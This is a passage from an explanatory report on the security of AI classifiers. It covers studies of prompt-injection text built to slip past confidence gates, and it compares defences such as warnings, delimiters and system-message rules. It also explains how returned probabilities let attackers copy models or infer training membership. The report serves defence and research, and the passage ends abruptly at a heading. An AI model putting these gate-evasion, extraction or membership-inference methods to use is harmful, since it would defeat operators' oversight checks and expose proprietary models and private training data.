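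| Kimi-K3 | 26%, 31% | 54%, 54% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 23%, 30% | 73%, 53% | 100%, 100% | 99%, 99% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 1%, 1% | too few hijacks | 74%, 75% | 94%, 77% |
| Jev 1.14 | 7%, 10% | 12 of 13, 68% | 11%, 16% | 90%, 59% |

On the three language models, the gate missed between 36% and 73% of the hijacks from the ordinary text. This happened despite the high AUROC because most clean answers were almost certain, and a gate that stops only 5% of them needs a low threshold. In the smaller run, the language models' thresholds were between 0.62 and 0.72. A hijacked answer with a top probability of 0.73 was less confident than most clean answers but still passed.

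The hijacks from the gate-aware text were more confident, with a median top probability between 0.96 and 0.99 on the language models in the smaller run. The gate-aware text also hijacked far more articles than the ordinary text did, so the attacker didn't have to accept fewer hijacks to get higher confidence. The AUROC for these hijacks was still between 0.65 and 0.78, but almost none had a top probability below the threshold.

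Raising the false-alarm target from 5% to 10% doubles the number of clean articles that people have to review, and it helped mainly against ordinary hijacks. At 10%, the gate missed 22% to 45% of ordinary hijacks and 86% to 100% of gate-aware ones. At 5%, gates based on entropy or on the margin between the top two probabilities missed 93% to 100% of gate-aware hijacks.

The film reviews gave similar results. On the language models, the gate missed 98% to 100% of gate-aware hijacks and 26% to 92% of ordinary ones. For GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-Flash, low confidence detected gate-aware hijacks no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51.

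### The effect of the calibration sample

The missed share for the ordinary text on GPT-6 Luna was 67% in the smaller run and 36% in the larger one. To test how much the choice of clean articles matters, Yao and colleagues kept the larger run's test articles fixed and repeatedly set the threshold on 100 clean articles drawn at random from the 500. In 95% of the draws, the missed share was between 24% and 64%. With 300 articles, the range narrowed to 28–46%.

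With samples of 100 clean articles, the threshold ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. An operator who tested one such gate could conclude that it stops three quarters of ordinary hijacks or only a third, depending on which clean articles were in the sample. The sample made little difference for the gate-aware text, since most of its hijacks had confidence well above any of these thresholds.

### Second opinions, warnings and rules

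Yao and colleagues also used news articles to test checks that an operator could add to the gate. In one, a second language model classified the same article. It gave the attacker's label for 99% to 100% of the gate-aware hijacks, for every pairing of the three language models. In another, they asked the same model again with the question reworded and the options reordered, and it gave the attacker's label every time.

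Jev worked better as a second opinion because it chose the attacker's label for only 10% to 12% of the language models' gate-aware hijacks. A gate that raised an alarm for low confidence or for disagreement with Jev let through about 11% of the hijacks on Kimi-K3 and 12% of those on Qwen3.8-Flash. The gate couldn't meet the 5% target for GPT-6 Luna at any threshold, because disagreement with Jev alone raised an alarm on 6% of the clean articles used to set the threshold.

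The researchers then tried to prevent hijacks instead of detecting them. One defence was a brief warning that the article was untrusted and that the model should not follow instructions in it. A stronger defence placed markers around the article and gave explicit rules for treating everything between them as data. The table shows how often the gate-aware text hijacked the model across 300 articles from the larger run.

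| Defence | GPT-6 Luna | Kimi-K3 | Qwen3.8-Flash | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Jev 1.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% | 15% |
| Brief warning | 99% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 9% |
| Markers, with rules after the question | 33% | not tested | not tested | 0% | 3% |
| Markers, with rules in the system message | 3% | 2% | 2% | not tested | not tested |

A system message is a part of the request reserved for the developer's instructions. Moving the same rules there reduced GPT-6 Luna's hijack rate from 33% to 3%, and also describing the task there reduced it to 1%. Placement had a larger effect against a text written specifically to defeat the markers, which hijacked 89% of articles when the rules came after the question but only 3% or 4% when they were in a system message.

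The rules changed accuracy on clean articles by at most one percentage point. When the rules were in a system message and the gate was also used, at most 1% of articles with the gate-aware text received the attacker's label without an alarm on each of the three language models. Most of this protection came from the rules. When the rules were placed after the question on GPT-6 Luna, the gate still missed 72% of the remaining hijacks. The researchers tested only three texts written to defeat the rules, on 100 articles each, so a determined attacker might do better.

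### Results on decision models

The two decision models were harder to hijack than the language models, but their weaknesses differed. The ordinary text almost never hijacked Microsoft-Decision-1, while the gate-aware text did so on about three quarters of articles, and most of those hijacks passed the gate. The brief warning alone reduced this to 0 of 384 articles in the larger run. Without a warning, Jev was hijacked less often than Microsoft-Decision-1 by the gate-aware text but more often by the ordinary text. The warning also helped Jev less.

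The gate was also somewhat more useful on these models. On film reviews, it missed between 8% and 59% of gate-aware hijacks, but the gate that missed 8% also stopped 12% of clean reviews instead of the intended 5%. On news, an attacker who first used queries to search for an effective text did much better, hijacking 95% of articles on Microsoft-Decision-1 and 78% on Jev.

*JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed threshold of 0.85 on seven systems, using 240 records from 16 tasks such as routing complaints and checking contract clauses. For each system, the study measured the share of decisions originally made with at least 0.85 confidence that an attacker could change to a wrong answer that also reached 0.85. The share was between 0.3% and 4.9% on Cloudflare's Clef, an open model called strands-2B and two versions of Jev. It was about 20% on GPT-6 Luna and another open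 model, decider-4b, and nearly 90% on GLiNER2.5, a small classifier.

These figures probably understate what an informed attacker could do. Unlike Yao and colleagues' gate-aware text, the attacks weren't designed with the gate in mind. They stopped once they had produced the wrong label, without trying to raise its probability further.

Attacks that fail to change a label can still overload reviewers. Birur and colleagues found that failed attacks pushed 66% to 91% of the confident decisions they targeted below 0.85. If a service's reviewers can check 500 messages a day, an attacker who sends 1,000 altered messages could add at least 660 to their queue. Raising the threshold would let fewer hijacks through but make the queue easier to flood.

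### Certified confidence

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee that the detectors above lack. It makes a classifier's output change slowly as the input changes, whatever method the attacker uses. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the technique from labels to confidence scores:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
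2. Run the classifier on each copy and average the probabilities for each class.
3. Calculate a lower bound, p, on the true average for the chosen class, to allow for luck in the random draws.
4. Calculate the guaranteed confidence for any change to the image of size R or less:

guaranteed confidence = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. R is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The formula works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily, which limits how far apart the classifier's average outputs for them can be. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the confidence is at least 0.91 after any change with R = 0.25 and at least 0.63 after any change with R = 0.5.

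The guarantee also works in reverse, which makes it useful to an operator who sees only the altered image. If the guaranteed confidence is above 0.5 for every image within R of the altered one, the original would have received the same label, as long as the attacker changed it by no more than R. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a higher minimum confidence gives a stronger guarantee but covers smaller changes. With the same σ and p, raising the minimum from 0.5 to 0.95 reduces the largest change covered from 0.58 to 0.17.

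The simple formula is often too pessimistic because it uses only the average. If every noisy copy gives the chosen class a probability of exactly 0.80, the formula still gives the guarantee for the worst case with that average, in which 80% of copies score 1 and the rest score 0. Kumar and colleagues' improved method also uses the share of copies that score above each of several levels. In this example, with 100,000 copies and a change as large as σ, it raises the guaranteed confidence from 0.43 to 0.75.

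### What certification costs and covers

Kumar and colleagues ran the classifier 100,000 times for each image. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) say about 2,000 runs are typically required, which they consider too expensive for many deployed systems. At OpenAI's price of 10 cents per million tokens, running a classifier on a 100-token message 2,000 times would cost 2 cents, compared with a thousandth of a cent for a single run.

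The guarantee covers only small changes. With brightness measured from 0 to 1, a change of 0.25 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour photograph alters each value by about a sixth of one of the 256 brightness levels. The attacks that Hosseini and colleagues used on much smaller images allowed changes of up to 1.74. Zargarbashi and colleagues report that an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5 was both correct and certified to keep its label on 53.6% of images for changes up to 0.25, and on 41.1% for changes up to 0.75.

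Certification doesn't make the confidence accurate. A classifier's confidence can be certified to stay near 0.90 under small changes to the input even if the classifier is wrong half the time at that confidence. Kumar and colleagues found little relation between a classifier's confidence in a label and the size of change for which that label was certified. An operator who wants protection against both ordinary uncertainty and small manipulations therefore needs to certify the confidence as well as the label.

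Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation by replacing the certificate with an ordinary threshold on a single noisy copy. They first run the full certificate on a few hundred clean inputs to find the ones it can't certify, then choose a threshold that noisy copies of those inputs rarely pass. On ImageNet, for changes up to 0.14, this reduced the number of runs per image from 2,000 to 51, most of them needed to choose the label. The share of images that were both correctly classified and approved fell from 56.1% to 48.5%.

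Both methods were also tested on a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. An attacker here adds words instead of changing pixels, so the certificates cover a number of added tokens. The table shows the share of articles that were both correctly labelled and approved.

| Added tokens covered | Full certificate | Single-copy threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| 1 | 84.7% | 66.3% |
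| 2 | 75.2% | 43.6% |
| 3 | 60.3% | 23.5% |
| 4 | 38.2% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 4.5% |

Five tokens is often less than a sentence, so these certificates don't cover most prompt injection. The method that needs less computation also gives a weaker guarantee, which is that on average the system approves an answer changed by an attacker for at most 5% of inputs. Like the average guarantees described earlier, it depends on the usual mix of inputs, so an attacker who repeatedly submits the kind of article that the threshold handles badly can push the rate above 5%.

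## How can returned probabilities be used to copy a model?

Each probability that a prediction API returns gives an attacker an equation involving the model's weights. For the simplest classifiers, a few dozen exact probabilities are enough to calculate every weight. No known attack does this for a large network, but an attacker can train a surrogate to give the same probabilities, often with far fewer queries than with labels alone. Withholding the probabilities makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it. For example, an attacker can train a copy of a language model on its written answers.

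### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers for yes/no questions. It multiplies each of the input's d features by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the bias, b, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b)))

Rearranging the formula gives the log-odds, which are linear in the input:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

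The attacker chose the features and received p, so only the d weights and the bias are unknown. Each query adds one linear equation, and d + 1 linearly independent equations are enough to solve for all the unknowns. The table shows the attack on a classifier with two features, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.5.

| Features sent | Probability returned | Log-odds | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
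| 0, 0 | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

The log-odds in the table come from the exact probabilities. An attacker who sees only the three decimal places shown would calculate a bias of 0.498 and weights of 2.000 and −0.996, which is almost the same classifier. An attacker with label-only access would see only "yes", "yes" and "no", which fit infinitely many classifiers.

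In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues trained logistic regression models on several public datasets and copied them using the returned probabilities. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Every copy gave the same labels as the original on all the inputs they tested, and the probabilities differed by less than a billionth. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not on the amount of training data.

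The same algebra works for a softmax classifier whose logits are weighted sums of the features, because its probabilities determine the differences between the logits. In principle, d + 1 exact probability vectors are again enough. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched numerically for weights that reproduced the returned probabilities. They used one query per unknown parameter, or 260 on average, and again got perfect copies.

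Small neural networks are harder to copy because their equations aren't linear, and the numerical search can end with weights that fit the answers only roughly. For a network with 2,225 unknown numbers, a copy made with 2,225 queries agreed with the original on 98.7% of test inputs, and one made with 11,125 queries agreed on 99.96%. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) classes all of these as equation-solving attacks, along with attacks that recover a model's hyperparameters, the settings its developer chose before training.

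### Tests on commercial services in 2016

Tramèr and colleagues also attacked models hosted by Amazon and BigML, which trained classifiers on customers' data and answered queries to those classifiers. The researchers had trained the models in their own accounts. All four copies in the table matched the originals on every input tested.

| Service | Task | Type of model | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
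| Amazon | Handwritten digits | Logistic regression | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Income | Logistic regression | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Credit risk | Decision tree | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Steak preferences | Decision tree | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

Amazon charged a hundredth of a cent per prediction, so the digit model cost 7 cents to copy and the income model 15 cents. Amazon also accepted queries with features left out and treated the missing ones as zero. This let the researchers isolate one weight at a time, as in the two-feature example.

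A decision tree needs a different attack because its probabilities don't change smoothly with the input. It applies a series of tests, such as whether an applicant's income is above 30,000, and gives the same label and confidence to every input that ends at the same leaf (the end of a branch). The confidence therefore helps to identify the leaf. Only two of the credit tree's 26 leaves shared both a label and a confidence. The researchers worked out the tree's tests by changing one feature at a time and noting where the output changed.

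BigML let model owners charge other customers for predictions. Anyone who needed more than 1,150 predictions from the credit model could therefore save money by copying it first. These models had at most a few hundred weights or leaves, so the results are weak evidence of what it would cost to copy a hosted language model. They still apply to an operator that serves a small classifier and returns precise probabilities.

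### Distillation

For a deep network, the attacker gives up on finding the original weights and trains a surrogate to imitate the answers. This is distillation, which developers also use legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. The attacker sends many inputs, saves the answers and trains the surrogate to minimise a loss. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, write the loss as

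L = Σ_n KL( softmax(z_n / T) ‖ softmax(ẑ_n / T) )

where z_n is the original model's logits for input n, ẑ_n is the surrogate's, and T is a temperature above 1. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities, q, is from another, p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

It is zero if the two sets are identical. The attacker doesn't need the logits, since temperature scaling also works on the returned probabilities.

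Training a surrogate on the full vector can correct mistakes that training on the label can't. Suppose the original gives the customer-service message probabilities of 0.84 for "billing", 0.11 for "technical" and 0.04 for "sales", but the surrogate swaps the last two. If the attacker has only the label "billing", the loss is −ln 0.84 = 0.17, the same as for a perfect surrogate. Training on the label also pushes the probability of "billing" towards 1, away from the original's answer. With the full vector and a temperature of 1, the KL divergence is 0.07 with the swap and zero without it, so training corrects the swap. A higher temperature gives the less likely classes more influence on the training.

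Labels also give an attacker little information about where the boundary between two classes lies. If two inputs get different labels, an attacker who sees only labels can search the line between them by repeatedly querying the midpoint, which halves the interval each time. Locating the boundary to within a thousandth of the line takes ten queries. For logistic regression, the attacker can calculate the exact point from the probabilities at the two ends, because the log-odds change at a constant rate along the line.

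### Accuracy and fidelity

Researchers measure a surrogate by its accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly, and its fidelity, which *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) defines as the share of held-out inputs on which it agrees with the original. Suppose the original is right on 900 of 1,000 test messages and the surrogate agrees with it on 950. The surrogate's fidelity is 95%, but its accuracy could be from 85% to 95%, depending on whether the 50 disagreements fall on messages the original got right or wrong.

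A rival who wants to sell the same service needs an accurate surrogate and may be glad if it avoids some of the original's mistakes, while an attacker who wants to study those mistakes needs fidelity. Measured fidelity also depends on the test inputs. When Tramèr and colleagues copied their 2,225-parameter network with only 1,112 queries, the copy agreed with it on 98.2% of realistic inputs but 94.3% of random ones.

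*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out that a fidelity figure means little without the number of queries used to obtain it. For this reason, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) gives the six attacks it compares the same query budget and trains a new surrogate for each.

### Copying with and without probabilities

The clearest comparison is still by Tramèr and colleagues, who attacked the same kinds of model using returned probabilities and using only labels. The table gives the average number of queries and, in brackets, how often the copies agreed with the originals on test inputs.

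| Type of model | With probabilities | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 (100%) | 827 (over 99%) |
| Softmax regression, more classes | 260 (100%) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) |
| Network with one hidden layer | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (about 99%) |

Copying a model from labels alone took 20 to 100 times as many queries as copying it from probabilities, and the copies were slightly worse. For the two regression models, the best label-only method trained a rough copy, queried the original on the inputs the copy was least certain about, and trained again. For the neural networks, this method was hardly better than sending random inputs. The researchers doubted that copying a network from labels would cost an attacker less than paying for the predictions.

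Prices have changed since then. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) tests label-only attacks on image classifiers using up to 102,400 queries. In one attack, the attacker starts with 100 images, ten from each class, and trains a surrogate on the original model's labels. The attacker then makes one altered version of each image, asks the original model to label the new images, and retrains the surrogate. Each round doubles the collection, so ten rounds use all 102,400 queries. At the price of OpenAI's Decisions API, 102,400 messages of 100 tokens each would cost about $1. Some tasks may need more queries to produce a good copy, but a hundred times as many would still cost only about $100.

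Attackers can copy a model with even fewer queries when the interface returns more than probabilities. Some services explain an answer by returning its gradient, which shows how strongly each part of the input affected the result. A single gradient reveals all the weights of a linear model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use such explanations, cites an experiment in which a surrogate of a digit classifier reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. In another experiment, on CIFAR-10 photographs, an attacker with probabilities and gradients but no training images built a surrogate with 81% accuracy using 2.5 million queries. DFME, an earlier attack without training images, needed 20 million.

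Probabilities help an attacker less if the attacker's inputs are unlike those the classifier was trained on. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports an attack that used everyday photographs and a different type of microscope image to copy a classifier for nine kinds of tissue. The surrogate reached 37.1% accuracy when trained on probabilities and 40.2% when trained on labels. Both figures are well above the 11% expected from guessing, and the difference between them may be due to chance. A classifier's probabilities can be erratic on unfamiliar inputs, which may explain why training on them brought no benefit.

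### What token probabilities revealed in 2024

In 2024, two groups used token probabilities to calculate facts about commercial language models that the providers had kept secret. A language model turns the text it has read into a list of h numbers, its hidden state, and multiplies this by a matrix W to get one logit for each token:

logits = W × hidden state

The model's hidden width, h, is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary can contain 100,000 tokens. Every logit vector is a weighted sum of the same h columns of W, so the vectors can vary in only h independent directions. If h were 2, for example, any two logit vectors that weren't multiples of each other could be combined to produce every other one.

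Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to measure the hidden width:

1. Send more than h different prompts and obtain the logits for each.
2. Put the logit vectors side by side in one large matrix.
3. Calculate the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the vectors vary in each independent direction.
4. Count the values that are clearly larger than the rounding errors. This count is the hidden width.

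On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a known width of 2,048, the count stopped rising after 2,048 prompts, and the estimate was off by one. For the smallest version of GPT-2, which has a width of 768, the method gave 757, but further analysis showed that the model does use only 757 directions.

The same calculation also recovers the final layer up to a symmetry. It gives W × G instead of W, where G is an unknown invertible h × h matrix. Replacing W with W × G and every hidden state with G⁻¹ × hidden state leaves all the logits unchanged, so no one can tell from the outputs which version the provider uses.

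The APIs did not return full logit vectors. They returned the log probabilities of the top five tokens, and they let callers add a "logit bias" to chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias, B, to four tokens at a time, so that these appeared in the top five along with the token that was already the most likely. If y_i is the log probability of a boosted token and y_R that of the usual top token, the difference between their original logits is

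z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

For example, if adding a bias of 20 to a token puts its log probability 13 above the top token's, its original logit is 7 below the top token's. Repeating this for a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries for each prompt, but measuring the width requires only slightly more than h tokens. The table shows the results for four OpenAI models, which the researchers attacked with the company's permission.

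| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding it | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all the widths were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish those of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. The singular values of nearly 6,000 outputs dropped sharply between about the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and faulty outputs would make the measured width too high. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, but a model that uses only some of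 its parameters for each token could have many more.

These attacks recovered only a model's last layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to the other layers, and no immediate practical harm from exposing the last one. A rival could use the width to estimate how large a model is, but couldn't run the model without the other layers. The results do let an attacker distill a model with fewer queries. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that once an attacker knows the directions in which the outputs vary, getting each new full output vector takes about 800 queries instead of 25,000.

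The method also requires a model to have more tokens in its vocabulary than hidden dimensions. A classifier with three classes has only three logits, so an attacker cannot tell from its answers whether its hidden width is 100 or 10,000. The method therefore does not work on a decision model that returns probabilities for a short list of options, although an attacker can still distil such a model.

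### How providers changed their interfaces

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. The researchers had suggested removing logit bias, or refusing requests that use both logit bias and log probabilities, because the attack is ten times cheaper with both. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped returning log probabilities for prompt tokens.

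Removing the log probabilities but keeping logit bias doesn't stop the attack. The attacker can raise a token's bias until the model chooses that token, and the bias needed reveals the logit. The best version takes 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API returns five log probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full vectors from an API without logit bias. However, removing it would also take it away from honest developers, who use it to block unwanted words and control the format of answers.

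Customers can also use returned probabilities to detect updates that the provider hasn't announced. Finlayson and colleagues showed that the directions in which a model's outputs vary can serve as a signature, which changes when the developer retrains the final layer. If the outputs change but the signature stays the same, the provider may have edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. The researchers argued that this use was a reason to leave the APIs as they were.

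By 2026, access to log probabilities varied by model. A user on OpenAI's developer forum wrote in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* that none of the company's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had offered them since o1-preview. Tests in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, found that several GPT-5 models returned them with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1 returned log probabilities for up to five tokens per position. GPT-5.2 returned the log probability of the chosen token but produced a server error when the user asked for two or more alternatives.

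GPT-6 Astra returns no log probabilities, and OpenAI doesn't let callers set its temperature. Carlini and colleagues had warned that a freely adjustable temperature could also leak logits over a series of queries, but OpenAI gives no reason for either restriction in its changelog. The Decisions API does return probabilities. Customers need them for their confidence gates, but the probabilities would also help a rival copy how GPT-6 Luna handles a particular task.

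### Copying from text alone

An attacker can train a surrogate on a language model's written answers instead of on probabilities. The surrogate learns to predict each token of an answer from the question and the tokens before it. Each token serves as a label chosen from the whole vocabulary, so a 500-token answer gives the attacker 500 labels from one query, while a classifier that returns only labels gives one.

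Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its model Claude in this way, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations.

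According to Anthropic, the companies wanted Claude's skills in coding, reasoning and using software tools. They collected good answers to train on directly and generated tasks for reinforcement learning. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which made the answer a longer and more useful training example. In others, it asked Claude to grade answers against written criteria. A developer could train another model on those grades even if they came as plain text without probabilities.

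Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the campaigns used token probabilities, so withholding them would probably not have stopped the copying. The campaigns could also switch to newer models as Anthropic released them. When a new version of Claude came out during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

Anthropic responds mainly by looking for suspicious traffic. A prompt asking for careful data analysis looks harmless on its own, but becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. The company has built classifiers to detect such patterns, tightened identity checks for the account types copiers exploited most, and begun sharing technical evidence with other AI developers. It is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training a copy without making them worse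 for customers.

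## What do returned probabilities reveal about the training data?

Returned probabilities can reveal whether a particular record was in a classifier's training data, because classifiers tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. The simplest attack labels a record as training data if the probability of its correct class exceeds a threshold. This works well only on badly overfitted models. A stronger attack compares the probability with those that similar models return for the same record, and can identify a small share of the training data with very few false positives. Withholding the probabilities forces the attacker to send thousands of queries instead of one, but doesn't prevent the attack.

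### A threshold on the correct class

Membership inference starts from a record that the attacker already has, such as the measurements of someone who may be a clinic's patient. Large networks often end their training nearly certain about the records they trained on and less certain about new ones. The attacker therefore sends the record, reads the probability p of its correct class and answers "member" if

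p > τ

for some threshold τ. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) describes this attack as a limit on the loss, −ln p, which comes to the same thing.

Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a probability above 0.99 for 90% of its training records and 60% of other records. An attacker tests 1,000 of each and flags every record above 0.99 as training data, which catches 900 training records and 600 others. The attacker is right about 1,300 of the 2,000 records, or 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, but 40% of the flagged records were not in the training data.

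### Shadow models

The attacker can't choose τ by looking at the target's training data, since those are what the attack is meant to find. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, solved this by training imitations of the target, called shadow models:

1. Collect data similar to the target's training data.
2. Train several shadow models on different samples of it, if possible with the same software or service that produced the target.
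3. Send each shadow model its own training records and an equal number of other records, and label the answers "in" or "out".
4. Train a second classifier, the attack model, to tell the "in" answers from the "out" answers.
5. Send the target the record in question and pass its probabilities to the attack model.

"Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models" tested an attack that uses a model's returned probabilities to infer whether a record was in its training data. The target models were trained with Google's and Amazon's services on 10,000 shoppers' purchase histories, sorted into 100 classes by shopping style. Half the tested records were in the training data, so guessing would have had a precision of 50%. The attack's median precision across the classes was 94% for the Google model and 74% for the Amazon model with its default settings, and it found nearly all the training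 records.

The table shows the results for several models from Google's service.

| Task | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, 2 classes | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Purchases, 10 classes | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Purchases, 50 classes | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| Purchases, 100 classes | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Hospital stays, 100 classes | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
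| Income, 2 classes | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |

The attack failed on the two-class models, which were hardly overfitted and returned only one independent number. The table doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the failure, because the purchase models became more overfitted as the number of classes grew. Overfitting also doesn't fully explain how vulnerable a model is, since one of the Amazon models had a larger gap between training and test accuracy than the Google model but was harder to attack.

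An attacker who has no data similar to the training data can generate some by querying the target model. The attacker starts with a random record, changes some of its features, and keeps the changes that raise the probability of a chosen class. Shokri and colleagues made 30,000 purchase records this way, using an average of 156 queries each, or about 4.7 million queries in total. The attack using these records had a precision of 90%, close to the 94% with real data, but it found only 53% of the training set's members.

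Later attacks needed less preparation. *ML-Leaks* (2018) used one shadow model instead of many, and *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* reports that its simple threshold attack was surprisingly close in accuracy to Shokri and colleagues' attack.

### A separate test for each record

A single threshold treats all records alike, but some are easy to classify whether or not the model has trained on them. A model may give a probability of 0.98 to a clear photograph of a horse that it has never seen, and 0.90 to a strange one only because it has memorised that photograph. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) reports that adjusting the threshold for each record greatly improves membership inference.

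Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, do this with a likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA. It asks whether the target's answer looks more like the answer of a model that trained on the record or of one that didn't:

1. Train many shadow models on random samples of similar data, so that half of them include the record.
2. Get each model's probability p for the correct class and convert it to log-odds, φ = ln[p / (1 − p)]. Log-odds roughly follow a bell curve, which probabilities don't.
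3. Fit one bell curve to the values from the models that included the record and another to the rest.
4. Query the target and calculate its φ.
5. Divide the height of the first curve at φ by the height of the second. If this ratio is above a threshold, answer "member".

The table applies the last two steps to the two horses, with invented averages and a standard deviation of 1 for every curve.

| Photograph | Average φ if not in training data | Average φ if in training data | Target's p | Target's φ | Ratio |
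|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4 | 5 | 0.98 | 3.89 | 0.54 |
| Strange | −1 | 3 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 120 |

A simple threshold of 0.95 would flag the clear photograph but not the strange one. LiRA flags only the strange one, because the model's answer for it is 120 times as likely if the model trained on it as if it did not.

The attack needs a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each took about six minutes to train, or about 26 hours for all of them one after another, but an attacker can use the same set to test every record. In a version that needs less computation, the attacker trains only models that exclude the record and checks whether the target's φ is unusually high compared with theirs. The attacker can train these models before knowing which records to test. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this version found at most a fifth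 fewer members than the full attack.

### Why researchers report very low false positive rates

Until LiRA, most researchers reported an attack's accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues use two imaginary attacks to show why this can mislead. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about the rest, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any user. Both are 50.05% accurate, but only the first harms anyone's privacy.

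They recommend setting a very low false positive rate (the share of non-members that the attack wrongly flags) and reporting the share of members that the attack finds at that rate. The table compares three attacks on the same image classifiers.

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-100 |
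|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues' shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The threshold attack's accuracy came mostly from recognising non-members. Every image in the 1% of CIFAR-10 images with the highest loss was a non-member, but only 48% of the images in the lowest-loss 1% were members. Identifying members from the classifier's most confident answers was therefore no better than random guessing.

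Low false positive rates matter even more when members are rare. If a share π of the people an attacker tests are members, the precision of the attack is

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

where TPR is the share of members it finds and FPR is the false positive rate. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 people were patients whose records trained a clinic's classifier. The simple threshold in the earlier example, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 60%, would flag 900 patients and 59,400 other people. An attack as good as LiRA on CIFAR-10 would flag 84 patients and 99 others at an FPR of 0.1%. LiRA also found 2.2% of CIFAR-10 members at an FPR of 0.001%, which here means 22 patients and about one other person. Most of the patients would be safe from this attack, but those 22 would not.

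### A more elaborate attack that did worse

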